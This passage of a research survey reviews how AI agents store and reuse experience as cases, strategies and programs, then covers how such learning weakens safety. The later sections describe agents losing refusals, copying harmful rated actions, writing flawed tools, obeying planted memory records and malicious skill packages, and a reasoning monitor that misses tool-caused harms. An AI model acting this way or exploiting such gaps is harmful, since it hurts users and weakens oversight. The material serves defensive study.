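The studies differ in how closely the stored runs matched the test tasks, how often a model revised its notes, and how much the agent read. The table includes two experiments from earlier sections. *Beyond Retrieval* compared full trajectories with notes written for each new task, and Zhang and colleagues tested repeatedly updated notes.

| Study | Stored runs and test tasks | How the system wrote notes | What the agent read | Better form |
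|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Different benchmarks | Once | Three items | Insights, slightly |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same tasks | Once, from five runs | Notes or a package | Packages over workflow notes |
| *Beyond Retrieval* | Same procedure, new details | Once, for the new task | One item | Notes |
| Lei and colleagues | Same procedure, harder tasks | Up to three times | Items from the same group | Trajectories, slightly |
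| Wang and colleagues | Same benchmark, new tasks | Over ten rounds | Retrieved items | Trajectories |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same benchmark, new tasks | Repeatedly | Logs of all runs, or notes | Logs on ALFWorld, mixed on AppWorld |

When the stored runs come from a different domain, most of their details are wrong for the new task. Kim and colleagues express this with a formula. They split the vector of a stored item into a general part g and a specific part s, and assume that its usefulness for a task with vector x is proportional to

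x · g − x · s.

Their conclusion that more abstract items always transfer better follows from the formula's minus sign, which makes every relevant detail reduce transfer. Within the same domain, a detail such as the menu path in the online shop can help, so the second term should have a plus sign there. The formula therefore describes transfer between distant domains reasonably well, but not learning within a single domain.

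Domain can't fully explain the difference, because notes also did better than trajectories in *Beyond Retrieval*, where the tasks shared a procedure. Those notes served a single known task, whereas the systems of Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept their strategies and updated them over many tasks. Repeated rewriting is the best-supported cause of poor notes, because Zhang and colleagues varied it while keeping the trajectories the same. It explains less of Lei and colleagues' result, because their packages did better with more frequent updates, although none was updated more than three times.

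The amount of text the agent reads determines whether the model or a search selects the relevant runs. When the agent reads the logs of all its runs, the model can compare each one with the current task, and no search can leave out the useful one. This works on ALFWorld, where runs are short. When a search picks only three runs, as in Kim and colleagues' test, a poor match takes one of the three places.

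The word "trajectory" also means different things in these studies. Kim and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and kept failed runs. Lei and colleagues shortened each run and added feedback from the tests. A record that identifies what failed is a safer example than a list of commands in which the agent has to notice the error message.

These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies varied the domain while keeping the runs, the amount of text and the number of rewrites fixed. Most consistently, details help when they are still true for the new task and do harm when they are not. A strategy can preserve this distinction only if it includes the conditions under which it applies. Gao and colleagues therefore propose storing each piece of knowledge with its conditions, sources and supporting evidence, and argue that without the conditions an agent can't safely reuse it elsewhere.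 *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends keeping the supporting cases, so that an agent can check a lesson's assumptions when a new task differs from the old ones.

Wang and colleagues found no benefit from having the agent read cases alongside strategies, so an agent that keeps its cases need not always read both. Their best results came from a system that keeps only trajectories, writes advice for each task and then discards it. Agents using it solved an average of 59.9 percent of tasks, 6.4 points more than with trajectories alone. The system also learned from earlier results which kind of advice to write, which may explain part of the gain.

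## Systems that move experience from one level to another

Several systems convert experience from one level to another. Their results mostly favor keeping more than one level, although showing an agent an extra level sometimes makes it perform worse. An agent could keep cases, strategies and programs, and choose among them for each task. Or it could treat the three levels as stages, collecting cases until it had enough to write a strategy, turning the strategy into a program once the steps were settled, and then deleting the cases.

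### AgentRR: the most concrete version that still works

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, propose a system called AgentRR, for "record and replay". The idea comes from debugging tools that record a program's run and reproduce it exactly. Exact reproduction rarely suits an agent, because the page or the request has usually changed, so AgentRR keeps several versions of what it records:

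1. In the record phase, a person or an agent does the task while the system logs each action and the state of the screen.
2. In the summary phase, a model turns one or more logs into a low-level version, usually a script with parameters, and a high-level version, a plan that isn't tied to one page layout. The system also produces check functions, which limit what the agent may do later.
3. In the replay phase, the agent picks a version, fills in the details of the new request, and carries it out under the checks.

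In the online shop, the low-level version might be the function `show_orders`, and the high-level version might be the rule about setting the filters and going through every page. The function runs faster and leaves little for the model to do, but it depends on the page layout. AgentRR is meant to use the most concrete version that still has the highest success rate. If the function can't do the task, the agent uses the rule instead, which requires a more capable model to work out the individual actions.

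Hu and colleagues treat code as the most abstract level, but in AgentRR it is the most concrete, because the scripts come directly from the log. An agent can therefore get a program from a run without first writing a strategy. Feng and colleagues also want AgentRR to add a more concrete version of each task it performs often, which would move experience from plans toward scripts.

### What the check functions check

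A check function can be a piece of code, or a rule in words that a small model applies. Feng and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Checks on the order of events stop the agent from, for example, paying before the user has confirmed.
- Checks on preconditions make sure that the agent has filled in any fields on which the next one depends.
- Checks on parameters compare the agent's entries with the request. In the shop, the filter would have to contain the dates the manager gave.
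- Checks on safety limits include the number of times a loop runs. Such a check could catch an agent that stops after the first of three pages.

The system is only as safe as these functions, so Feng and colleagues want people to audit them, which is easier than auditing a whole model.

Feng and colleagues tested AgentRR only in a case study with one web form. A check stopped the agent from filling in the date field after the gate field. The form would have accepted this order, but no recorded run had used it. Such a check requires new runs to resemble earlier ones, so it can block a correct new solution as well as a mistake. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on the form without finishing it, but they give no time or success rate for AgentRR. They also propose, but did not test, a public store of recorded experience and the use of a large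 model to record tasks for a small one to replay.

### Lifelong Robot Library Learning: old tasks as a test

An older system does move from cases to programs in a fixed order. In Tziafas and Kasaei (2024), in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning*, GPT-3.5 writes code that controls a simulated robot arm. Their system, LRLL, alternates between a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. During the wake phase, a teacher supplies a few example tasks, each with code that solves it and code that checks the result. The model proposes variations and combinations of these tasks, attempts them in simulation, and stores the solutions that pass. The sleep phase turns these cases into functions:

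1. The system converts each stored program into a syntax tree, which represents its commands and how they nest. It groups programs whose trees are the same apart from the names and constants.
2. For each group, the model writes a shared function, with the differences as parameters, and the function joins the library.
3. The model rewrites the teacher's examples so that they call the new functions.
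4. The agent attempts the tasks from the wake phase again, starting with only the rewritten examples in memory.
5. If it fails a task that it had solved before, the system puts a rewritten solution to that task back into memory.

In the shop, a program that lists February's cancelled orders and one that lists March's refunded orders would have the same tree, so they could both become `show_orders`. A mechanical rule groups the programs, whereas models that wrote strategies often grouped unrelated runs. However, the rule separates programs that do the same job in different ways.

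Replay in step 4 means redoing the old tasks, not reading old runs, to test whether the new functions can replace the stored cases. A failure brings an example back but doesn't remove a function from the library. ASI's rerun is stricter because it can keep a function out.

The table shows success rates averaged over four stages of increasing difficulty. The new tasks combine skills from the current stage with earlier ones.

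| Version | New combinations (%) | Combinations from the previous stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's examples in every prompt | 65.1 | 78.9 |
| Functions written without the wake phase | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| Practice and retrieved cases, no functions | 80.6 | 89.6 |
| Full system | 88.1 | 93.5 |

Practice and retrieved cases added 15.5 points on new combinations, and the functions added another 7.5. Functions written from the teacher's examples alone made the agent worse, because the model tended to write a separate function for each example. It needed several similar cases before it could write a general function. The sleep phase cut the memory needed for stored examples to about an eighth. But new functions did not improve performance on tasks from earlier stages.

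### Memp: full runs, scripts or both

LRLL's ablation removes the functions but never the cases. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels separately and together. Its agents read full runs from the benchmark's training data, "scripts" that a model had written from those runs, or both. The scripts are procedures written in words, so they are strategies rather than programs. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved on the development set and then the test set.

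| What the agent read | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.3 / 42.1 | 39.2 / 35.0 | 44.9 / 41.3 |
| Scripts | 66.7 / 56.4 | 56.1 / 53.6 | 66.2 / 61.9 |
| Full runs | 67.2 / 74.3 | 69.3 / 71.8 | 64.5 / 69.6 |
| Both | 87.1 / 77.9 | 82.5 / 74.7 | 85.7 / 77.2 |

The combination beat the better single form every time, by 13 to 20 points on the development set but only 3 to 8 on the test set. Agents that read both also had more text, so the extra level may not account for the whole gain.

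In Fang and colleagues' results, scripts did worse on the test set than on the development set with all three models, while full runs did better on the test set. This contradicts their conclusion that scripts generalize better to the test tasks and full runs suit the development tasks.

They also write that every form of memory improved results on both of their benchmarks. This is wrong for the TravelPlanner score that measures whether a plan meets the user's fixed requirements. With memory, GPT-4o's score fell from 12.9 to between 5.5 and 9.8, and Claude's fell from 33.1 to about 30. Only Qwen improved, from 7.3 to 14.2 with both forms of memory. Stored trips were planned around other people's requirements, which may be why they misled the two stronger planners.

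*DuoMem* (Hosseini, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ALFWorld comparison with smaller models. It used one handmade example run for every task instead of retrieving similar runs.

| Model | Nothing | Scripts | Full run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 59.3 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.3 | 22.9 | 35.0 | 41.4 |

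Here the combination did best with two models, but the full run did better with the other two. Model size doesn't explain the pattern.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models in *Memp*. It solved 87.1 percent of tasks with no memory and 91.4 percent with both forms of memory. The no-memory rate is more than twice the one Fang and colleagues report, which could be because the prompts or step limits differed. The large gains in *Memp* depend partly on a low starting point.

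### SkillX: three layers of text

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillX*, have the model GLM-4.6 attempt each training task four times. From the successful runs, it extracts three kinds of skill:

- A planning skill lists the main steps of a task and leaves out exploration and backtracking.
- A functional skill explains how to complete one of those steps, including the pattern of tool calls.
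- An atomic skill adds notes on a single tool, such as typical settings, constraints and common errors.

For the shop, the planning skill would be to find the cancelled orders and then count them. A functional skill would be instructions for filtering the list, and an atomic skill would be a note that the list shows 20 rows per page. The agent reads all three as text, so SkillX produces strategies separated by scope rather than programs to call. Before storing a skill, the system checks it against the official tool descriptions and rejects it if it uses a tool or parameter that doesn't exist.

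For a new task, the agent retrieves plans from similar tasks and rewrites them to fit. It then uses each step of the new plan to search for functional and atomic skills. The rewritten plan is used only for this search and is left out of the agent's instructions because it might contain invented steps.

On AppWorld, SkillX raised success from 27.7 to 35.1 percent with Qwen3-32B, from 46.9 to 56.4 percent with Kimi K2, and from 60.3 to 64.9 percent with GLM-4.6. When Wang and colleagues removed layers of skills, the best combination differed by model. GLM-4.6 did best with planning, functional and atomic skills together, and Kimi K2 with functional and atomic skills. Qwen3-32B did best with planning skills alone, because it tended to copy the detailed skills instead of adapting them. Functional skills contributed most overall, but removing atomic skills also caused a substantial drop, since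 they cover details that the tools' descriptions omit.

Extracting the three layers accounted for only 2.1 points of GLM-4.6's 4.6-point gain. One round of refinement raised its score from 62.4 to 64.3 percent, but a second lowered it to 61.5, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated refinement on few training tasks can overfit. Without refinement, the agent scored 64.6 percent after practicing with tools it had neglected or misused. The main results probably overstate the gain slightly because they use the best version for each benchmark, which included this practice on AppWorld but not on a test of tool calling.

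### Do the levels form a sequence?

Some programs depend on earlier cases. LRLL needed several solved tasks to write a useful function, and *ProcMEM* turns records of past episodes into executable skills, each with conditions for starting and stopping. But systems can go from cases to programs without extracting a strategy first. AgentRR can derive a script from a log, and ASI writes functions from a single run.

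Earlier levels also remain useful after a system has produced later ones. An agent can fall back on a plan when a script breaks, and it can test new functions on old tasks. Different parts of a system may need different levels. *LEGOMem* (2026) divides past runs into units and distributes them between an agent that coordinates the work and agents that carry out the subtasks. The coordinator's memory proved critical for dividing up and delegating a task.

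An operator still has to test which stored forms a particular model can use, as the results for Qwen3-32B and the smallest Gemma model show.

### Procedural Memory Distillation: from notes to weights

A system can also train the model on its notes so that the model no longer has to read them. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) does this with three kinds of text. "Experience" is the model's attempts at a problem, with scores and feedback. "Insights" are strategies and lessons drawn from the attempts at one problem, and "behaviors" are advice drawn from a group of similar problems. The system stores no programs.

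During training, the same model acts as student and teacher. The student answers a problem x without notes. The teacher has the notes m in its context, along with feedback or a correct solution g from the current attempts. It doesn't write its own answer. Instead, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer y. Training reduces the loss

L = Σ KL(π_student(· | x, y_<s) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, m, g, y_<s)),

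where the sum runs over the positions s in the answer, and y_<s is the part before position s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. It falls to 0 when they agree. The student thus learns to answer as it would with the notes in front of it. New attempts then lead to new notes, so the store changes along with the model.

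The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on science questions in four subjects. The frozen model read the notes as it answered, while the trained model answered without them.

| Notes in the store | Frozen weights (%) | Trained weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 74.4 |
| Experience | 55.9 | 74.3 |
| Experience and insights | 58.3 | 75.7 |
| Experience, insights and behaviors | 57.2 | 77.2 |

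When the model's weights were frozen, raw experience supplied most of the gain, and behaviors slightly lowered the score. During training, raw experience added nothing, while insights and behaviors both helped. One likely reason is that the training method already shows the teacher a correct solution from the current attempts when there is one, so older solutions add little new information. The differences are small and vary by subject. Adding behaviors during training raised the score in materials science from 78.2 to 83.6 percent but lowered it in physics from 75.2 to 74.1 percent.

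Outdated notes hurt performance much more. When Liu and colleagues trained the model with a fixed set of notes written before training, it scored 65.0 percent, 9.4 points less than with no notes. They tested the method on science questions and programming problems, and don't claim that it works for agents on long tasks.

### What is lost outside readable text

The trained model needs no search and no notes in its prompt, but people can't inspect or delete what it has learned, as they could with notes. In early runs on biology questions, about 39 percent of the insights were shortcuts, such as references to answer letters or general test-taking tricks. The researchers could find these by scanning the text. After they changed the instructions for writing insights, the share fell to about 3 percent.

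The evidence of what the model absorbed is indirect. During training, it used words such as "strategy" and "behavior" more often in its answers. Its median biology answer was 474 tokens, compared with 185 for the model trained without notes, and much of the extra text compared the answer options or resembled the stored advice. This shows that its way of answering changed, but not which notes caused the change.

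Text is also easier to move between models. Notes from Qwen3-8B improved the accuracy of models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With five retrieved notes, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model without notes.

A model trained on past runs can still benefit from having text to read. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned small models on successful runs by Qwen2.5-72B and also gave them scripts written by that model, along with an example run. Qwen3-4B solved 42.1 percent of ALFWorld tasks with training alone, 56.4 percent with the text alone, and 77.9 percent with both. For Qwen3-8B without the text, training lowered the success rate from 40.7 to 37.1 percent. That model did best, at 67.1 percent, when it read one full run without having been fine-tuned.

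## How learning from past runs can weaken safety

An agent that completes more tasks after learning from past runs can also become more likely to do something harmful. The experiments described so far would mostly miss this, because they counted completed tasks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared how agents behaved before and after learning from experience. They call learning that leads to unintended harm "misevolution", and they tested for it in stored memory, tools, workflows and model weights.

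### Copying an action that earned a good rating

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for a refund long after the deadline. The agent grants it, and the customer gives five stars. The harness stores the run as a success because the rating is its only measure of success. When the next late request arrives, the agent reads this case and grants another refund, so the shop loses money each time.

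Shao and colleagues tested this kind of replay with 40 handmade cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent past actions with the feedback they had received, then a new request. None of the seven models responded unsafely without the stored experience, but with it they did so about 72 percent of the time on average. In one medical case, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

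The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the test shows what a biased history does but not how often one arises. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent built its own history. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

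*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the test with 11 newer models. It builds on work by Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also took part in the original study, so it isn't a fully independent check. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the published results.

| Field | No stored experience | With stored experience | With stored experience and a cautionary prompt |
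|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

In customer service, ten of the eleven models responded unsafely in 90 to 100 percent of cases when they had stored experience. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, so the effect, though strong, is not inevitable. In sales, most models behaved unsafely even without stored experience, so memory explains only part of the rate of unsafe responses there.

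In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the models' memory contained misleading entries from the start. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 71.6 to 87.8 percent over three rounds. Without this feedback, it rose from 75.9 to 80.1 percent. On questions about subjects such as health and money, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67 percent of the time with memory and 27 percent without it. On tasks with tools, however, Qwen3-32B did about as badly without memory as with it, so memory doesn't explain those failures.

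### Strategies that favor action

A strategy can spread the refund habit further, because "Offer a refund when a customer is unhappy" applies to every complaint, including those from customers who only want their late parcel delivered. Even sensible strategies can make an agent less likely to refuse a harmful request.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent draw strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-Bench Verified, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 percent of such requests before learning and 54.4 percent afterward. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, so it did not fulfill most of the requests it had stopped refusing.

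In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks to test whether such experience is enough to weaken safety. AWM's workflows raised the rate of unsafe behavior for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. With ReasoningBank's strategies, GPT-4o completed 51 percent of harmful browser tasks, up from 37 percent without them. When the researchers replaced the strategies with equally long instructions, it completed 38 percent, so most of the increase came from the content of the strategies rather than the length of the prompt.

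Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which the agent had switched from safe to unsafe behavior. Most of the stored advice covered how to carry out a task but not when to decline one. A procedure for lighting a flame, for example, is harmless in a recipe but dangerous in other requests. In a minority of cases, the advice mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent finish a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to complete. Some of the measured loss of safety therefore came from the agent becoming more competent. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

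### Programs that carry a flaw into later tasks

If the shop's agent writes a function, `approve_refund`, that doesn't check the deadline, every task that calls the function skips the check too. The model may not notice, because it sees a single action with a reassuring name.

Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but required a security precaution. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. This total includes 34.5 percent in which the tool was vulnerable and 31.0 percent in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which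 can be enough to identify a patient.

In the 2026 replication, the rate for tools was between 24 and 56 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a rate of zero before learning, but it counts only failures in which the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools could not score above zero. This baseline doesn't show how often an agent that writes new code each time would make the same mistakes.

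*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with an identical one that did not learn. Both worked as personal assistants, with no attacker involved. The researchers repeatedly revised the test tasks to find versions on which only the learning agent would fail. Across all the tasks they tried, the learning agents failed on safety in 32 percent of attempts and the others in 24 percent. In the final set of 720 tests, the rates were 43.9 percent and zero. Agents that could change their tools or skills failed most often, in 55.8 percent of their tests, compared with 38.8 percent for agents that changed their standing instructions and 37.1 percent for those that changed how they handled memory. Because the researchers searched for failures, these figures do not describe ordinary use.

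One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request. Flaws like this are hard to detect from the model's reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning of Kimi K2.5 stopped about 90 percent of harmful outputs caused by instructions or memory, but only 54.8 percent of those caused by tools and skills.

### Planted records and harmful packages

An attacker can exploit the same mechanisms by getting a false record into an agent's memory or a harmful package into a public collection. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as office assistants that sometimes read documents containing false details. Without a defense, the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action ranged from 2 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. The models differed mainly in what they saved.

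For skill packages, several researchers have searched public collections:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious packages in a snapshot of 98,380, or about one in 630. A single actor accounted for 54.1 percent of the activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.
- *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious packages spread over seven collections, some of which already had security checks.
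- Jiang and colleagues, in their survey of agent skills, describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious packages in one marketplace. The packages stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

The true numbers may be higher, since reviewers can confirm only the packages that a search finds. The counts also don't measure how many people installed those packages. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that its 703 examples came mostly from a few large campaigns, so the rate can change quickly.

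Agents are poor at rejecting harmful code without a reminder. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of ordinary software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of the six models tested refused 7.3 percent of the time. In a replication, newer models adopted between 82 and 95 percent of the harmful projects.

A harmful procedure can also outlast the request that introduced it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents saved skills from a mix of harmful and harmless tasks. They then started a new session with the same skills and only harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

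### Inspecting and undoing what an agent has stored

Cases, strategies and programs can all be kept as readable text, but they hide different faults.

| Level | What a reviewer can examine | What the reviewer may miss | What an undo must also cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | The steps, result and rating | A good rating for a bad action | Later cases that copied it |
| Strategy | The wording, and the source runs if the system kept them | A missing condition, or advice that never mentions refusing | Merged and rewritten versions |
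| Executable skill | The code, tests and permissions | A flaw that appears only with new inputs | Other programs that call it |

This comparison is an inference from the mechanisms above, since none of these studies measured how reliably people review each kind of item. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates a skill as only partly verifiable before use, and a record of past runs as not verifiable at all. Code is the easiest to test and to restore to an earlier version, but deleting a faulty refund function doesn't recover the money it has already paid out.

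Marking a record as withdrawn may not stop an agent from using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. None handled every case correctly. Two returned both policies, ranked the old one higher, and led agents to the unsafe action in more than 40 percent of trials. The agents couldn't tell from the text which policy was current. The researchers' remedy is a check that removes withdrawn records just before the agent reads them. It works if the memory system shows which records are withdrawn, or if the two records plainly contradict each other.

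A system can remove everything that came from a bad source only if it has provenance, a record of each item's origin. *memorywire* (2026) tests recovery after someone has planted 30 harmful entries in a store. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system removes the bad entries, keeps the good ones and prevents the bad ones from returning. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored only 0.036 because the planted facts sounded plausible. Provenance and rollback, which restores an earlier state, worked best. The developers designed both the memory format and the benchmark, so this result needs an independent test.

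Changes to a model's weights are harder to reverse selectively. Shao and colleagues gave one model additional safety training after self-training had made it less safe. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.8 percent, still below its level before self-training.

### Defenses and their costs

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defenses by whether they act before the agent stores an item, when it reads the item, or before it acts on what it read. The defense with the least overhead is a warning at reading time. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. Unsafe responses in the 40 rating cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, but neither rate returned to its original level. In the replication, a warning about outside code reduced Gemini 3 Pro's adoption of harmful projects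 from 95 to 3 percent but barely affected Kimi K2, which still adopted 87 percent.

Xie and colleagues instead gave agents a tool for correcting their memory and, for question-answering tasks, a web search tool for checking facts. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round answers that were unsafe fell from 67 to 19 percent.

Motwani compared two approaches: showing a model where each memory came from, and enforcing rules based on that origin. Under the enforced rules, a detail from an outside document could not trigger a payment or a data transfer until the user confirmed it. The table shows the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

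| Model | No defense | Origin shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Showing the origin was nearly enough for four models, but for the other two, the software had to enforce the rules. The remaining 5 percent for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. The defense also made agents ask the user more questions. With no attacker present, agents using the defense completed 86 percent of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89 to 100 percent without it. The planted texts were simple, and a determined attacker might do better.

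Restricting permissions applies the same principle to programs. Badhe and colleagues propose that a skill should run only if

T_s ⊆ T_permitted,

meaning that every tool the skill requests is on the list allowed for the current task. A package for counting orders could then never issue a refund. They state this as a design rule and do not measure its effect.

There is better evidence for reviewing skills before storing them. Mao and colleagues built a system in which one model looks for unsafe steps in each proposed skill and checks the skill's history. A second model can delete or narrow those steps but can't add text. The system also retires skills that later lead to harm. With two learning methods on the OpenClaw agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. However, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 percent, because the edits sometimes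 removed steps it needed. Another version of the system accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. With that version, the agent completed 52.0 percent of its harmless tasks, and harm was 5.3 percent.
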